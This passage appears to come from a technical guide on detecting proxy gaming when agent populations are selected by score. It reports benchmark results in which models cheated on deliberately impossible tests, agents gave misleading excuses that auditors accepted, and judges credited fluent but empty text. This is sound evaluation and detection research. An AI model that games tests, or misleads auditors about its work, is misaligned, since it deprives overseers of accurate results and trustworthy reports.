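The gap between score and value can shrink even as value falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update can raise a time-limited score while lowering the true one. Suppose a program solves all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks another. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10 and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 20 to 10, so the gap has closed. The company should therefore plot both score and value, not only the difference between them.

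Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed noise alone can't explain a falling value curve. The fall could come from gaming, harder tasks, or a rewriting model that damages the agents' instructions. Comparing the population with one whose agents are copied or retired by lottery can help rule out the last two.

Mahmoud and colleagues measure gaming more directly. Their judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, they take the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and calculate the share that all three audit judges reject. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The support company could run the same check on points that a copy earns but its parent did not.

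### Why survivors give a misleading picture

Auditing only the agents that remain can mislead designers, because selection weakens the correlation between score and value among survivors even when nothing is wrong.

Suppose score and value are normally distributed across the population and have a correlation of 0.60. The company keeps the top 25% by score. The survivors' scores are now close together, with a standard deviation only 0.49 times that of the whole population. The other influences on value are as strong as before. The correlation among the survivors is:

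r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the original correlation and k is the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.49. The result is 0.35. A designer who audited only the survivors might conclude that the score had stopped working, although its relationship to value hadn't changed.

The company could reverse the formula to recover the original 0.60, but the formula assumes that value rises with score along the same straight line across all scores. That assumption fails if the top scorers are gaming the score. The company can avoid this problem by auditing the retired agents too.

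The slope of value against score is a better guide than the correlation, because selecting on the score leaves the slope unchanged. If ten extra points of score go with four extra points of value across the whole population, the same should be true among the survivors. The company can fit a line to the lowest-scoring three-quarters of agents and extend it upwards. If the top quarter falls well below the line, higher scores no longer bring as much extra value as they do lower in the range.

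When Nian and colleagues first checked their small model, they picked 20 programs at random from across the search, added the starting program, and tested all 21 at full size. The small-model and full-size rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They also report a correlation of −0.80 for programs that could change the training method, but this comes from only five programs and they claim no significance for it. All five did worse at full size than the starting system, which is stronger evidence of divergence.

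Picking the top scorer from many candidates can widen the gap between score and value. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, and a small test stood in for the full benchmark. The two scores agreed for most of the 114 programs in one group, but the program with the highest test score was badly flawed. The more programs the researchers chose from, the more often they picked that one, so the winner's average benchmark score fell. A second group of 83 programs had no such flawed top scorer, and the winner's average benchmark score did not fall.

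### Finding the component behind the gap

Once the curves have diverged, the designer can audit each component separately. Suppose the support company's average score has risen by 13 points, from 65 to 78. The judge's clarity grade, which makes up half the score, rose from 70 to 90 and added 10 points. Closed requests added 2 points and cheaper computing added 1. Human readers using the same scale find that clarity rose only from 70 to 72. Nine of the 13 points therefore come from the judge's grade without a matching gain in clarity.

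The company can then remove the grade from the formula, rank the existing agents again and audit the new top five. This takes little work, but it doesn't show how agents would evolve without the grade. To test that, the company would need to run several populations with the grade and several without it, all from the same starting agents. A single run of each isn't enough because chance affects which lines survive. Audited value could fall in the runs without the grade even if agents were gaming it, since the grade may also have rewarded some useful work.

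When components of a score overlap, removing them one at a time can fail to show which ones agents are gaming. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary, removing one changes little because the other two still reward it. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they randomly dropped criteria from the score during training. If each of three similar criteria has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. They therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group.

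Randomly dropping criteria is also a partial remedy. For the largest model, dropping about half of them at each step raised the late audited score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The audited science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when the criteria stayed fixed.

### Checking that inheritance affects the score

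Before blaming selection for a divergence between score and value, a designer should check that the traits agents inherit influence their scores at all. *When Evolution Cannot Evolve* (Golubenko, 2026) reports a case in which they didn't. Night Shift, Golubenko's automated software developer, evolved six settings, including the choice of model and prompt style. Over 28 generations and 477 mutations, average fitness fell from 0.641 to 0.594, and no mutation produced a measurable improvement.

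Four of the six settings never reached the task, and other parts of the software overrode the remaining two. Scores depended mainly on the type of task, with research tasks averaging 0.773 and one group of other tasks averaging 0.481. The top 20 sets of settings had received more than their share of research tasks, so their higher average score (0.849, compared with 0.503 for the rest) was not good evidence that selection had worked.

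Golubenko recommends several checks. A designer can alter one inherited setting and see whether the output changes, or compare evolved agents with randomly generated ones. Scores should also take account of the type of task:

adjusted score = (score − average for that type of task) / standard deviation for that type

When agents are ranked by their scores relative to the average for their tasks, an agent that scores 7 on tasks with an average of 5 ranks above one that scores 8 on tasks with an average of 8.

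The report describes one system and relies partly on the operator's reading of his own code. He didn't run the comparison with random settings. The score fell, so the failure wasn't proxy gaming, although Golubenko calls it a form of Goodhart's law. Designers who see score and value diverge in such a system can rule out selection as the cause. A change in the mix of tasks would be more likely.

### Tasks that can't be solved honestly

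Designers can also detect gaming by setting tasks that no honest agent can pass, like those in Vaid's experiments. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a language model altered one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, the model added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told agents to stop and report faulty tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

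ImpossibleBench checked its SWE-bench tasks by running the original correct solution and an empty one. If either passed, the task wasn't impossible, and ImpossibleBench removed it. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. It couldn't check its LiveCodeBench tasks this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. Giving it the option to stop work and flag a task for human attention reduced its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

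A designer could give every generation a few impossible tasks, which agents can pass only by cheating, and plot the pass rate. These tasks must not count towards fitness, or the designer would be copying agents for cheating. A rising rate would suggest that exploits are spreading. But the rate doesn't estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution is available. A low rate may also mean that agents lack the skill to cheat or have recognised the test.

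### Fresh tasks and empty text

Fresh tasks, like held-out data, show whether agents have merely fitted the tasks used for selection. The hidden tasks in *ParetoRSI-Gym* test the same abilities as the visible ones but share no items with them, and the hidden programming tasks come from a different benchmark.

Testing agents on new tasks doesn't reveal an exploit of the grader. A settings file that turns failed tests into passes, for example, works equally well on new tasks. The audit therefore needs a different grader as well as new tasks.

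The company can test a judge model without running any agents by giving it fluent text with no useful content alongside short, plain accounts of real work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a related measure, the false-pass rate, which is how often a judge passes work that failed. The test needs to include good work because a judge that fails everything would have a perfect false-pass rate. AgentBazaar's stricter prompt, which gave almost everything a zero, could have done well on the empty text.

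Imitating the right vocabulary can raise a score even when the work is no better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a model's explanations were scored on how well they matched the expected ones. A change to the prompt raised that score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations copied the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

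### Fixed, improving and changing tests

Agents adapt to whatever test the designer uses, so a natural response is to keep changing the test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this approach in a mathematical simulation without language models.

Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a test signal, which affects the model's score, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. The correlation ρ between signal and value represents the quality of the test. When both are normally distributed around zero, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is:

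1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The figure is 25% when ρ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.8. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied. In some versions, copies also have a few beliefs replaced with random new ones.

With a fixed test and exact copying, someone who saw only the final scores could not have told a useless test from a perfect one. Scores ended between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the quality of the test, while true value ranged from −0.03 with the useless test to 0.40 with the perfect one. With the useless test, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from the expected 25% to 35%.

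In another version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were counted as deceptive. The increase probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the 32% includes every harmful belief with a positive signal, including some from the other two clusters.

Mutation gave selection more variants to choose from. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while average true value stayed slightly below zero.

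Eicher then compared changes to the test with a fixed-test baseline. The changing test added questions, some of them aimed at common deceptive beliefs. The improving test became more correlated with true value over time.

| Version | Change in test score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Changing test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improving test | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Changing and improving test, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

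Changing the questions alone made matters worse. Improving the test reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points, and the combination reduced it by 9 points. Eicher concludes that only the combination improved score, value and deception together, but his figures show no significant change in the score. He also didn't test the three ingredients in pairs, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

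In the simulation, the test was assumed to improve, whereas real designers have to find a better one. The results still suggest that a score may fall when a better test replaces a worse one, even if the agents haven't got worse. A designer who changes the test should keep some old tasks in every round, because otherwise scores from different tests can't be plotted as one curve.

### Where detection fails

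An audit can miss the same flaws as the score if both use the same criteria. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger judge, other strong judges using the same list of criteria preferred it to the original model, but judges without the list preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete, which the list rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Even a better judge couldn't detect this while using the same list. The company should therefore have some outputs judged against the written target alone.

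An auditor can also accept a bad excuse. In *ImpossibleBench*, two judge models reviewed records of the agents' work and caught 86% to 89% of cheating cases on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, an agent cited "backward compatibility" to justify an answer that contradicted its instructions.

An audit becomes part of the selection rule when its results decide which agents are kept. Suppose the support company runs ten populations, audits 59 outputs from each and keeps the population with the best result. If all ten truly solve 70% of requests, the winner will appear to solve about 79% through luck alone. Repeated choices of this kind would also favour agents that can fool the audit. The system by Srikanth and colleagues uses private data to decide which changes to accept, so measuring its gap between score and value also requires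 separate data that selection never uses. The support company can act on its regular audits if it reserves another sample for a final audit.

Sometimes the value becomes visible only later. If the company waits 30 days to see whether a customer writes again, its agents will go through 30 rounds of selection before the first audit is complete. A single lineage could fill the population after six rounds. Selecting less often would help, as would keeping old designs to return to.

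An overall rate can hide a change in the kind of gaming. If one exploit falls from 5% of outputs to zero while another rises from zero to 5%, the total stays at 5% and a successful repair looks useless. Counting each type separately reveals the change but takes more audits, because each type is rarer than gaming overall. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size, one of which was cases where an answer met only part of a requirement. The mix barely changed during training, so an overall rate would have been adequate there, but they had to count the types to find that out.

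### What to report with a gaming rate

A gaming rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. If 100 of 1,000 outputs pass the score's test and an audit finds that ten of those passes are exploits, the rate is 1% of outputs or 10% of passes. The 65% that Mahmoud and colleagues report is a share of newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that 65% of answers were exploits.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. Where the details were available, they recorded benchmark results with the dataset version, and attack results with the model, the judge and the number of attempts allowed. They also recorded how much each defence reduced usefulness. The number of attempts matters because, on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated an average of 38% of the time when they could resubmit and 33% when they could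 not.

Many published results also do not report uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A sound report of a gaming rate should therefore state:

- the target value and what counts as gaming;
- the number of exploits and the number of outputs audited, with a confidence interval;
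- how the designer chose the outputs, from which generations, and whether they include the work of retired agents;
- the versions of the models, instructions, tasks and evaluators, and the number of attempts allowed;
- how often the audit misses exploits and flags honest work;
- whether anyone used the audit to choose agents or decide when to stop;
- the rate for each type of exploit, and the rate in a population selected by lottery;
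- how well the agents did the task honestly.

The support company's report might begin, "Before retiring any agents in round 12, we audited three random replies from each of the 20. Three of the 60 replies closed a request without solving the problem (5%; 95% confidence interval 1% to 14%). In an earlier trial, the same audit missed four of 20 known cases and wrongly flagged one of 50 good replies."
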